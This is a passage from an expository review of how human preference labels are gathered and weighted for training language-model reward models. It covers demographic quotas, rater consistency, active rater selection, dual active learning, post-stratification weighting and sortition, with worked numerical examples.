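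Users may not notice the lower confidence. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that optimising a language model against the reward can turn a small reward gap into a large change in the model's answers. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the fully optimised model gives answer 1 with odds of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$ to 1, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.85 makes the model give answer 1 more than 99.9% of the time. Equal sampling reduces that to 88%, so B's members, who choose answer 2 in 70% of comparisons, would see it 12% of the time.

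When there are more than two answers, the ranking also depends on how often each one appears. Halpern and colleagues describe an idealised case with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. There, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by how often a random rater prefers them to a random alternative, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in how often an answer appears can change the ranking. In its example, one group's rewards for three answers are 6, 1 and 4, and those of a second, equally large group are 3, 9 and 4. Answer 2 has the highest average reward. It ranks first when answer 3 makes up 2% of the candidates, but answer 1 overtakes it when that share is 4%.

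Answers 1 and 2 almost tie head to head, but raters prefer answer 1 to answer 3 about 57% of the time and answer 2 to answer 3 about 52% of the time. More labels would not change this. If everyone shared the same rewards, the idealised model would rank the answers correctly however often each one appeared. But when groups conflict, an active sampler can change which answer wins without anyone deciding that it should, because by design it alters how often answers appear.

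### When extra labels do help

Now suppose both groups tend to prefer the same answer. The prompt is a request for help planning meals during Ramadan, and answer 1 is more accurate about when people eat. A's members, few of whom fast, choose it 55% of the time, and B's members choose it 90%. The budget covers 25 labels for this pair.

With five labels from B, answer 1 will lose the vote by chance about 10% of the time, and the model will learn the wrong order. With 13 labels from B, the chance of this falls to about 0.3%. This helps B without making the ranking worse for A, since A also leans towards answer 1. But the model will overestimate how strongly A prefers answer 1, because the answer's expected share of votes rises to 0.73.

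If the groups had identical preferences, a label from B would be no more useful than one from A. For a pooled model, sampling by rater group is therefore most useful where the groups agree on the ranking but one has clearer or better-informed views.

### Do demographics identify the right groups?

In the example so far, we assumed that someone knows who belongs to A and B. In practice, developers mostly have demographic categories, which are weak predictors of what one person will choose.

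The closest evidence on chatbot answers comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which used PRISM to predict how 1,307 people ranked answers in conversations the model had not seen. A pooled model got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding people's demographics and their experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. The most useful personal information, people's written feedback on other conversations, raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, whereas a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. People did differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they liked long answers, but the median participant had held only six conversations, too few to measure those tastes reliably.

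Two other studies had similar results. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that PRISM participants tended to prefer answers with a less human-like tone, with no significant differences by race, gender or age. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) compared answers with and without safety improvements. Native speakers of South Asian languages had 50% lower odds of preferring the safer answer than native English speakers, but there was no significant overall effect of language, location or experience.

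Other studies use ratings of offensive text, which have many more labels per item. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in three such datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

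These figures sound negligible, but they can hide sizeable differences between groups. Suppose 59% of one group and 41% of another choose answer 1. Two people from the same group will agree 51.6% of the time, and two from different groups 48.4%. The gap in agreement is only 3.2 points, even though the groups have opposite majorities. In general, if the groups choose answer 1 at rates $p$ and $q$, the average agreement within groups exceeds the agreement between them by

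$$(p-q)^2.$$

A gap of 3.1 points therefore corresponds to a typical difference of about 18 points between two groups. A difference of that size barely helps predict one person's choice, but it can determine which answer a group prefers when opinion is almost evenly split.

Wang and colleagues do find that demographics help more with averages than with individuals. When they gave language models a rater's demographics and asked them to reason about the effect of those demographics, accuracy for individuals rose only from 58.7% to 58.8%. The average squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for group averages and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the average of all raters. They explain that averaging cancels out individual quirks and leaves the small demographic effect visible.

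Part of the improvement may come simply from more varied predictions. Without demographics, a model has only the text and will tend to predict the same yes or no for everyone who rated it. Adding demographics makes its predictions vary, and their average will usually be closer to the average rating of a divided population. This would also explain why the largest gain was for the average of all raters, where differences between groups should matter least.

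### Combinations of attributes

A single attribute such as gender may be too crude for grouping raters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) combines at least seven attributes per rater, including education, political ideology, race and sexuality, to predict individual ratings of hate speech and toxic comments. Its best demographic model had an F1 score of 0.73 on hate speech and 0.65 on toxicity, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for a model with a separate output for each rater and no demographics. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model.

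Zhang and Çöltekin present this as a challenge to a 2023 study in which Orlikowski and colleagues used one attribute at a time on the same toxicity data and found no gain over randomly shuffled groups. But nearly all the raters in Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech test set also appear in its training set. Seven attributes together can single out one person, so the model may have learned the habits of individuals rather than what their groups have in common.

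*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people on five tasks, such as judging politeness and sentiment. For raters in the training data, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it an ID number for each rater improved them much more. Once the model had the ID, demographics added almost nothing. Demographics had helped mainly with raters whose combination of attributes was unique and so identified them. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics barely improved predictions.

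The result for unseen raters is the one that matters for recruitment, because a developer would use demographics to decide which new people to ask. The four attributes don't include political ideology, so this experiment can't rule out that ideology would help.

Raters' earlier answers about other items usually predict their ratings better than demographics do. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used a language model to turn each rater's earlier answers into a short description of their values. These descriptions were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded both. All the demographic attributes together were more informative than any one of them, and combining them with the description generally gave the best predictions. But this method can't describe someone who hasn't rated anything yet.

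### Raters who disagree with themselves

A label that goes against the majority may reflect a minority opinion, or it may come from a rater who would choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want chatbots to use remembered information, ten participants judged 75 comparisons twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". These rates are rough because the sample was so small.

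If each person has a usual choice and makes it with probability $q$, they will give the same answer twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A self-agreement rate of 68% gives $q = 0.8$. In the example with groups A and B, every member of A could favour answer 1 and still choose answer 2 a fifth of the time. Out of 100 labels, A would then supply 16 choices of answer 2 and B only 14, so more than half of the dissenting labels would be slips by A.

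Asking the same people again separates the two. Only 20% of the A raters who chose answer 2 would choose it again, compared with about 77% of the B raters who chose it, assuming B's members are equally consistent.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect a real preference. They found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side, so a score may have fallen because the other answers were better that time. Even when a person's scores vary, the way they rank the answers can stay the same.

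Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. However, someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter may therefore have removed people who sincerely see less harm, and fair sampling is supposed to protect minority views like theirs.

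Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so there is no sign that this filter would mostly exclude one demographic group, though it could still exclude one side of a disagreement. It would be safer to repeat a random sample of comparisons and give less weight to raters who contradict themselves than to judge raters by the spread of their scores.

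### Missing and sensitive attributes

When raters' demographics are missing, a model can learn about raters from their labels. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) learn a list of numbers to represent each rater from that rater's labels. On a dataset of offensive tweets, this method had an F1 of about 70% for individual raters, compared with 67% for a model that ignored who was rating. A model with a separate output for each rater scored 62%, because many raters had labelled too few tweets.

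Such methods at least need to know which labels came from the same person. Without that, the 70% vote for answer 1 looks the same whether or not groups A and B exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers aren't enough to identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three are needed. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine even the average reward across types, but that linking each comparison to one other by the same person allows an approximate correction. A pseudonymous ID can provide that link, and it is easy to collect and less sensitive than religion or ethnicity.

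When datasets record demographics, people usually report their own, and the categories don't always match across datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues found only four attributes that all five of their datasets shared. Mistakes in the recorded demographics also make groups look more alike. If 10% of the people recorded as B really belong to A, B's apparent probability of choosing answer 1 rises from 0.30 to 0.35. A sampler can't target people who decline to answer, and the data don't show whether they resemble those who did answer.

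There is some evidence that people are uneasy about the use of such data. Participants in PRISM-X rated ways of personalising a chatbot for usefulness, comfort and sense of control. Methods that rely on a person's explicit feedback averaged 74.2 out of 100, while those that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. These participants had already agreed to link their survey answers to their conversations, so the wider public may be less willing. However, they were asked about personalisation, and people may feel differently about giving their age to balance a sample.

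Combining attributes increases privacy risk. A combination unique enough for a model to recognise someone's labels may also let a reader of a public dataset identify that person.

### Are demographic quotas worth having?

The best argument for quotas is that groups' average preferences can differ widely. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 language models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

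The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so their ranks could easily shift by chance. But this would affect all three attributes, so it probably doesn't explain why age stands out. A developer who recruited only young raters could well choose the wrong model for older users.

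Quotas protect against this kind of lopsided recruitment. In the two-group example, if only 5% of raters came from B instead of 20%, answer 1's share would rise from 0.70 to about 0.78. Quotas help much less when recruitment is already representative, because they then improve the precision of the overall average only by removing chance variation in the mix of groups. If an attribute explains 6.2% of the variation in labels, this improves precision about as much as collecting 6–7% more labels.

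The main objection is that members of a group disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues' survey found wide differences within every country, so a few raters can't represent their country. Dividing groups more finely quickly increases the number of labels needed. Petrova and colleagues used 22 overlapping groups based on age, ethnicity and politics. Crossing the three attributes would have produced 96 separate groups. Measuring a reward model's accuracy to within 5 points takes 350 labels per group, so the total would have risen from 7,700 labels to 33,600.

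Quotas also can't resolve a conflict between groups in a pooled model, but they can help reveal one if enough members of each group judge the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues balanced the Community Alignment sample by age, gender and ethnicity, but even the prompts with many raters may have only ten. A group that makes up a fifth of the raters would supply about two of those ten labels. Distinguishing B's 30% from an even split takes about 20 labels from B on the same pair. Getting them would take 100 raters recruited in proportion to population, or 40 with a quota of 20 from each group.

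## Does choosing the rater as well as the item recover minority judgements?

A quota sets the number of raters from each group before labelling starts. A sampler could instead choose a rater for each item during labelling, using earlier labels to work out who sees things differently. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that active learning needs to choose raters as well as items wherever people's judgements legitimately vary, because it then matters who gives the label. Most tests of choosing raters with real people's labels have used ratings or classifications of single texts. The exception is dual active learning, which chooses raters for comparisons.

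### Four rules for picking a rater

The most direct test is by van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Their method, ACAL, first selects a batch of texts, either at random or by uncertainty. It then picks one rater for each text, adds that person's label to the training data, retrains the model and repeats. They compared four rules for picking the rater:

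- Random: any available rater.
- Label minority: find the label that is rarest in the data so far, and pick the rater who has given it most often.
- Semantic diversity: pick the rater whose earlier texts are least like the new one.
- Representation diversity: summarise each rater by the texts they have labelled and the labels they gave, and pick the one least like the others available.

None of these rules uses demographics. Semantic diversity doesn't use opinions either, since it only considers which subjects a rater has already covered.

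The main test was a classification task using DICES, a dataset in which 172 raters judged whether a chatbot's responses in 990 conversations were safe, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". Each conversation has 73 labels on average. The model predicted how raters' labels would be distributed. Van der Meer and colleagues scored its top prediction by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here, and its whole distribution by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. They also calculated both scores for each rater and averaged the scores for the worst-scoring tenth of raters.

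| Labels used | F1, majority label | F1, worst-off tenth | Divergence, overall | Divergence, worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 59.0 | 12.3 | 0.105 | 0.479 |
| Random rater | 53.2 | 16.7 | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Label minority | 55.5 | 15.5 | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| Semantic diversity, random texts | 61.0 | 16.4 | 0.103 | 0.447 |
| Semantic diversity, uncertain texts | 63.1 | 18.4 | 0.098 | 0.447 |
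| Representation diversity | 58.9 | 16.9 | 0.142 | 0.370 |

The best F1 for the worst-off tenth was 18.4, compared with 12.3 when the model trained on all the data. But picking single raters at random reached 16.7, so most of the gain came without deliberate selection. One possible reason is that the active methods could select the model from their best round, while training on all the data had no rounds to choose from.

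The remaining 1.7 points could easily be noise. Each batch contained 5% of the available labels or one label for every training text, whichever was smaller. In DICES, 5% of the labels is about 2,900 and there are only 792 training conversations, so every batch included every conversation and the rule for selecting texts had no effect. The other three rater rules gave identical results with random and uncertain texts, but semantic diversity scored 16.4 with one and 18.4 with the other. Scores can therefore differ by two points even when the conversations and the rater rule are the same, and each score is an average of only three runs.

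Representation diversity had a larger effect. Compared with random raters, it cut the worst-off tenth's divergence from 0.453 to 0.370, but raised overall divergence from 0.100 to 0.142. A model can produce this pattern just by making all its predictions less confident. Suppose it predicts an 80/20 split between two labels. A rater who always gives the less popular label has a divergence of 0.61 bits from this prediction, and one who always gives the popular label has a divergence of 0.11. If the model switches to 50/50, both have a divergence of 0.31. The dissenter's divergence falls by about half, even though the model is no better at predicting when people dissent.

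The other results fit this explanation. The worst-off tenth's F1 was 16.9 with representation diversity and 16.7 with random raters, so the model's top predictions suited them no better. By the end of the run, the labels collected by representation diversity showed roughly the right amount of disagreement for only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% for random raters. Van der Meer and colleagues found that it made opinion look more divided than it was. They think such rules are more promising early on, when there are few labels and most conversations look more unanimous than they are. But the advantage after 10,000 labels was modest, with roughly the right amount of disagreement in 32% of conversations for representation diversity, 33% for label minority and 27% for random raters.

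ACAL's label savings are also of limited use for preference data. It used 30–38% fewer labels than the full dataset, but that still left about 45 to 51 labels per conversation, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons had only one.

### Too few raters to choose from

ACAL brought little benefit on two other datasets. One has about 35,000 tweets classified by moral content, with four labels per tweet on average. The other has about 50,000 social media comments rated for aspects of hate speech on five-point scales, with three labels per comment. Van der Meer and colleagues simulated active learning on both by revealing labels that people had already given, so a rule could pick only from the three or four people who had labelled each text.

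When an item has only a few raters, there is often no dissenter among them. If 20% of people hold a minority view, the chance that none of them is among four random raters is $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. With three raters it is 51%, and with 73 it is practically zero. Raters' histories can also be too short to show how they tend to judge. The hate speech dataset has 8,000 raters, so each supplied only about 19 labels. These results don't show that rater selection would fail if a company could ask anyone in a large pool to label any text.

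On the hate speech task, F1 for the worst-off tenth of raters was zero under every method, including training on all the data. These raters always disagreed with the model's top prediction, and no choice of raters can fix that while the model predicts the same answer for every rater.

An earlier method avoids this restriction. In *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023), the model has a separate output for each rater, so its uncertainty about a post's label can differ between raters. Wang and Plank tested it on two datasets of posts classified as hateful or not, with 6 and 18 raters. With about 30% of the labels, it came close to the results of training on all the data. However, the rule they recommend selects only the post, using uncertainty measured across all the raters' outputs together, and then collects every available label for it. The version that picked the individual rater whose label was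 most uncertain did well on only one of the two datasets. The method also needs the same raters to stay available long enough to model each one, and it cannot model people outside that pool.

### Picking raters for comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the rater together. They extend D-optimal design, which selects the comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights. Each rater has a rationality parameter $\beta \geq 0$, which measures how closely their choices follow the reward. For a pair whose answers differ by $d$ in their features, the probability of choosing answer 1 becomes

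$$p = \sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top d).$$

Each differentiation of the log-likelihood now brings out a factor of $\beta$. The first derivative becomes $(h-p)\,\beta d$, where $h$ is 1 if the rater chooses answer 1 and 0 otherwise, and the information from one label is

$$I = \beta^2 p(1-p)\,dd^\top.$$

A higher $\beta$ raises the squared factor but lowers $p(1-p)$, as a larger gap between the answers does. The table shows the result for a pair with a reward difference of 1.

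| Rationality $\beta$ | Chance of choosing the higher-reward answer | $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

A rater with $\beta = 5$ nearly always picks the better answer, so their choice gives little information about how much better it is. A rater with $\beta = 2.4$ makes occasional mistakes, and how often they make them shows how large the gap is. In general, the most informative rater has $\beta \approx 2.4/|\theta^\top d|$, so closer comparisons need more reliable raters.

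Liu, Shi and Sun prove that the most rational rater is not always the most informative. They conclude that developers should not rely only on lawyers to judge answers about law, since people from other fields can offer valuable insights. The theorem doesn't support this reason, because every rater in the model has the same reward weights $\theta$. A non-lawyer's judgements can differ from a lawyer's only by being noisier.

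In a simulation with 20 raters and 1,000 labels, the error in the estimated weights was 3.30 for random selection, 2.16 when the method chose only raters, 1.48 when it chose only comparisons and 1.25 when it chose both. Liu, Shi and Sun then tested the method on PRISM, turning participants' scores into 42,306 comparisons. They sorted raters into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, and estimated a separate $\beta$ for each group on each topic. With a budget of 5,000 labels, choosing both raters and comparisons produced the most accurate reward models. The answers these models picked from sets of two to four had an average human score of about 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for models trained on randomly selected labels. The advantage halved with larger batches.

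These averages cover all raters, so they don't show whether small groups gained. PRISM participants scored answers to their own prompts, so we can't tell from the data how another group would have judged the same pair. The budget also leaves out the labels needed to estimate $\beta$. With 308 combinations of group and topic, there are only about 110 training comparisons for each on average, and fewer for small groups.

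### Do dissenters look unreliable?

If $\beta$ measures how closely a rater's choices follow the shared reward, a rater who wants something different will appear to have a low $\beta$. In the two-group example, 80% of group A and 30% of group B choose answer 1, and the pooled reward difference is 0.85. With that difference held fixed, the $\beta$ that best fits a group's choices is the log-odds of its choosing answer 1 divided by 0.85, which is $1.39/0.85 \approx 1.6$ for A and $-0.85/0.85 = -1$ for B. Liu, Shi and Sun's model requires $\beta \geq 0$, so the best fit it allows for B is zero. At that value, B's labels carry no information under the model, and the sampler gains nothing by choosing B to label such pairs again.

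Most dissenters agree with the majority about many things, but the sampler can still favour other raters over them. Suppose two raters are equally consistent, each making their usual choice 90% of the time. One shares the majority's view on every comparison, while the other shares it on 70% and takes the opposite view on the rest, which all concern religion. The dissenter will side with the majority $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$ of the time. If every pair has a pooled reward difference of 1, the fitted $\beta$ is 2.2 for the conformist and 0.66 for the dissenter. One label then provides 0.43 units of information if it comes from the conformist and 0.10 if it comes from the dissenter, so the sampler would value the dissenter's labels less than a quarter as much.

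Dual active learning estimates $\beta$ separately for each topic. This restores the dissenter's $\beta$ on every topic except religion, where the fitted value falls to zero. The sampler would then select this person for every topic except religion, the only one on which their answers could have added new information.

Allowing $\beta$ to be negative solves the problem of who gets asked, but it creates a worse problem, because the model then counts B's votes towards the answer B rejected. The information depends on $\beta^2$, so the sampler scores a rater with $\beta = -2.2$ as highly as one with $\beta = 2.2$. But each label moves the reward weights in the direction $(h-p)\,\beta d$. When a member of B chooses answer 2, $h = 0$, $p = 0.3$ and $\beta = -1$, so this is $+0.3\,d$, which raises the reward of answer 1.

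Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do allow rationality to be negative, and they model it as a function of contextual information such as gender and age. They interpret a value of zero or below as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". A whole demographic group could receive a negative value for disagreeing with the majority.

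This danger comes from an assumption common in research on choosing raters, that there is one true ranking of the items. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) define a rater's rationality by how often the rater mistakenly prefers a less valuable item, which presupposes such a ranking. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) weighs raters' accuracy against their cost and also assumes they all share the same values. It acknowledges that raters' values can differ but leaves that case out of scope. The assumption is reasonable for checking arithmetic or code. For questions of taste or belief, Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey describes the main problem as deciding what to estimate: an average, a subgroup's preferences, an individual's, or some compromise.

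The derivation shows what these models would do if groups had opposite preferences, but none of the experiments measured how often the models exclude real dissenters. Liu, Shi and Sun tested their method with errors in $\beta$ and found it stable, but they added only positive errors, which can't make a sincere rater seem to have no useful opinion.

Ordinary quality checks carry a similar risk when they remove people who disagree with the consensus. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) instead try to measure whether raters are consistent with themselves. They show a language model ten of a person's labels, ask it to predict the rest, and remove the person if the predictions are poor. They tested this on comments rated for toxicity on a five-point scale, which they reduced to "offensive" and "non-offensive". The check flagged many people whom CrowdTruth, a standard check based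 on agreement with others, did not.

However, a rater could answer consistently and still fail the check if they come from a culture whose views the language model predicts poorly. At the recommended threshold, the check removed about 30% of raters in one dataset and 45% in the other, and Democrats were generally the most likely to pass. Dutta and colleagues report that models then predicted each political group's majority view better. This doesn't show that the removed raters were careless, because removing sincere people with unusual views would also make the remaining labels easier to predict.

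Repeated comparisons avoid this problem. The conformist and the dissenter above would each give the same answer twice 82% of the time, so a $\beta$ based on repeats would be the same for both. A developer could then deliberately look for dissent. ACAL's label-minority rule does not carry over to comparisons, because "answer 1" is an arbitrary label. An equivalent rule would pick raters who often choose the answer the reward model ranks lower and who make the same choice when asked again. Without the repeat check, the rule would favour people who click at random. Even with it, a pooled model would still have to give both raters the same ranking.

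### Asking people where a language model is wrong

Another approach uses a language model to find the groups that most need human labels. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) describe this method, Perspective-Driven Inference, in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. It estimates each group's average rating rather than training a model to predict ratings. A language model first rates every text, and people rate a small random sample. A second model, trained on that sample, predicts the language model's squared error from a rater's demographics. The method then collects more human ratings with probabilities proportional to the predicted error. It uses the human ratings to correct the language model's, weighting each human rating to offset its chance of selection.

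Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ratings of how polite emails were and 1,000 of how offensive Reddit comments were, both on five-point scales. GPT-5.2 supplied the machine ratings, and the method could use 200 human ratings. The table compares the method's average error, in percentage points over 20 trials, with that of the same kind of correction based on human ratings collected uniformly at random.

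| Age group | Politeness, uniform | Politeness, adaptive | Offensiveness, uniform | Offensiveness, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 35–49 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Average | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

In the politeness task, the oldest group received 12.2 human ratings on average instead of 9.2, and its error fell by 2.4 points. Errors for the younger groups nearly doubled, but the oldest group still had the highest error, so worst-group performance improved. In the offensiveness task, the oldest group's error fell by only 0.4 points, while the youngest group's error tripled to 7.3. This was higher than any group's error under uniform sampling, so the adaptive method reduced worst-group performance.

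The youngest group hardly lost any ratings in the offensiveness task (85.1 on average, down from 87.0), so a lack of labels can't explain its larger error. A more likely reason is that unequal weights make an average noisier, though with 20 trials some of the difference may be chance. The adaptive method targets errors, which can also take labels away from a scarce group. Black raters supplied 6.8 offensiveness ratings on average under this method and 9.0 under uniform sampling.

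The human ratings were still valuable. When GPT-5.2 answered as if it were the rater, with no human correction, its error for the oldest group's offensiveness ratings was 28.4 points.

To test when adaptive sampling beats uniform sampling, Mehrotra and colleagues simulated 10,000 yes-or-no labels, 90% from a large group and 10% from a small one. They conclude that it does when people label at least 20% of the items, because the method needs enough labels to learn where the language model fails. This seems to conflict with an appendix, where the advantage in precision is largest when people label few items. Adaptive sampling was especially useful when the small group made up less than 10% of the data and the language model's error rates for the two groups differed by more than 20 percentage points.

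Like worst-group sampling, the method can oversample groups that are just hard to predict. Suppose a language model estimates one group's average rating correctly, but members' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The model's average squared error for that group is $1.2^2 = 1.44$. For another group, the model's average is off by 0.5 and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, so the error is $0.5^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.06$. The method would send more human labels to the first group, even though the model already gets its average right. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the method oversamples groups whose members disagree with each other, even if those groups are well represented. This makes sense for estimating an average, since a divided group needs more labels for the same precision. For training a reward model, it could waste labels on disagreements, as uncertainty sampling does.

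Mehrotra and colleagues suggest extending the method to preference data but have not tested it on comparisons. The method can help only if the language model's errors differ between groups. In two further datasets, on irony and hate speech, they found no significant differences and did not run the method. They recommend checking the initial random sample for such differences before deciding whether to sample adaptively. Li and colleagues measured regional gaps of 3 to 8 points in reward models' accuracy, far smaller than the 20-point differences that made adaptive sampling most valuable in the simulation.

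## Does changing whose feedback is collected change the trained model?

Balancing the raters is worth the expense only if it changes the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. They used DPO to train one model on women's ratings and another on men's, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black raters. The two groups in each pair supplied the same number of ratings.

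The model trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than the one trained on men's. On emotional awareness, the model trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than the one trained on conservatives', and the model trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than the one trained on Black raters'. How the ratings were combined mattered more than who gave them. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating for each answer.

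Everyone rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, so, unlike in PRISM, people's choice of topics can't explain the differences. Chance may explain part of them. Each person rated only five answers and each answer had about three raters, so two groups' ratings often covered different answers. Two random halves of the raters would also have produced slightly different models. Ali and colleagues repeated the training on seven language models, but all seven were trained on the same people's ratings, so the repetition doesn't rule out chance.

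Training on one group alone is also a far bigger change than a developer would normally make. A more realistic goal is to raise a group's share of the feedback from, say, 5% to 20% to match its share of the population, either by collecting more labels from the group or by giving its existing labels more weight.

### Counting some raters more than others

Pollsters have long used the second option. Post-stratification gives each respondent in group $s$ the weight

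$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s},$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the sample. When several attributes matter, pollsters often use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one attribute at a time and repeats until all of them match.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies post-stratification to training data by copying labels. Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, but two thirds of the raters are type A. The weights are $0.5/0.667 = 0.75$ for A and $0.5/0.333 = 1.5$ for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR uses one copy of each label from A and two copies of each label from B.

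They tested this with simulated raters who judged whether 3,000 real tweets were offensive. If a share $p$ of people found a tweet offensive, type A raters did so with probability $p-\beta$ and type B raters with probability $p+\beta$. With six A labels and three B labels per tweet, the expected share of "offensive" labels is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(p-\beta) + \tfrac{1}{3}(p+\beta) = p - \tfrac{\beta}{3}.$$

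At $\beta = 0.3$, the largest value tested, the share of people offended by a tweet is 10 percentage points too low in the data. Copying B's labels brings the expected share back to $p$. A small language model trained on the data with these copies predicted the share of people offended about as accurately as one trained on a balanced set of raters. Without the copies, its error grew with $\beta$.

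The copies made almost no difference to F1, which depends only on whether the model labels each tweet offensive. A 10-point shift changes the majority label only for tweets that 50–60% of people find offensive. Modest weights likewise rarely change which answer a pooled reward model ranks first. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, PAIR helped only on tweets where opinion was almost evenly split. The simulation favoured PAIR in one respect, because group membership was the only reason raters differed.

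Real attributes explain much less. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. If weighting raises a group's share of the votes on a pair of answers by 15 points, and its members choose answer 1 at a rate 18 points different from everyone else's, the pooled vote moves by $0.15 \times 0.18$, or 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues' data on offensive text imply a typical difference of about 18 points between demographic groups, so we should expect small effects.

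### Why weights are not a substitute for new labels

Unequal weights also make estimates less precise. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, proposed measuring this by the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the PAIR example, six labels have a weight of 1 and three have a weight of 2. The effective sample size is $12^2/18 = 8$, even though the training data now contain 12 rows per tweet. Three new labels from B would have raised it to 12.

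Suppose that group B makes up 20% of the population but supplies only 50 of 1,000 labels. B's labels get a weight of 4 and everyone else's get 0.84, which reduces the effective sample size to about 680. Weighting gives B a 20% share of the influence on the average, but the model is still trained on only 50 labels from B, and a mistake in any of them counts four times.

Sampling and weighting therefore move a pooled model towards the same compromise between groups, but only sampling reduces data scarcity. Weighting costs nothing if someone recorded the raters' attributes. When groups' preferences conflict, new labels have little advantage over weights, since neither can resolve the conflict.

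An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, found that drawing a scarce group's examples more frequently works better in training than giving them larger weights, even though the two are statistically equivalent. A simple case suggests why. If each ordinary training step halves a model's error, drawing an example five times leaves about 3% of the error. Drawing it once with a weight of 5 makes a single step five times as large, which overshoots and leaves 150% of the original error in the opposite direction.

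### Choosing a panel by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) introduces Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), which uses sortition to decide whose comparisons train a language model. Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot, as organisers do for some citizens' assemblies.

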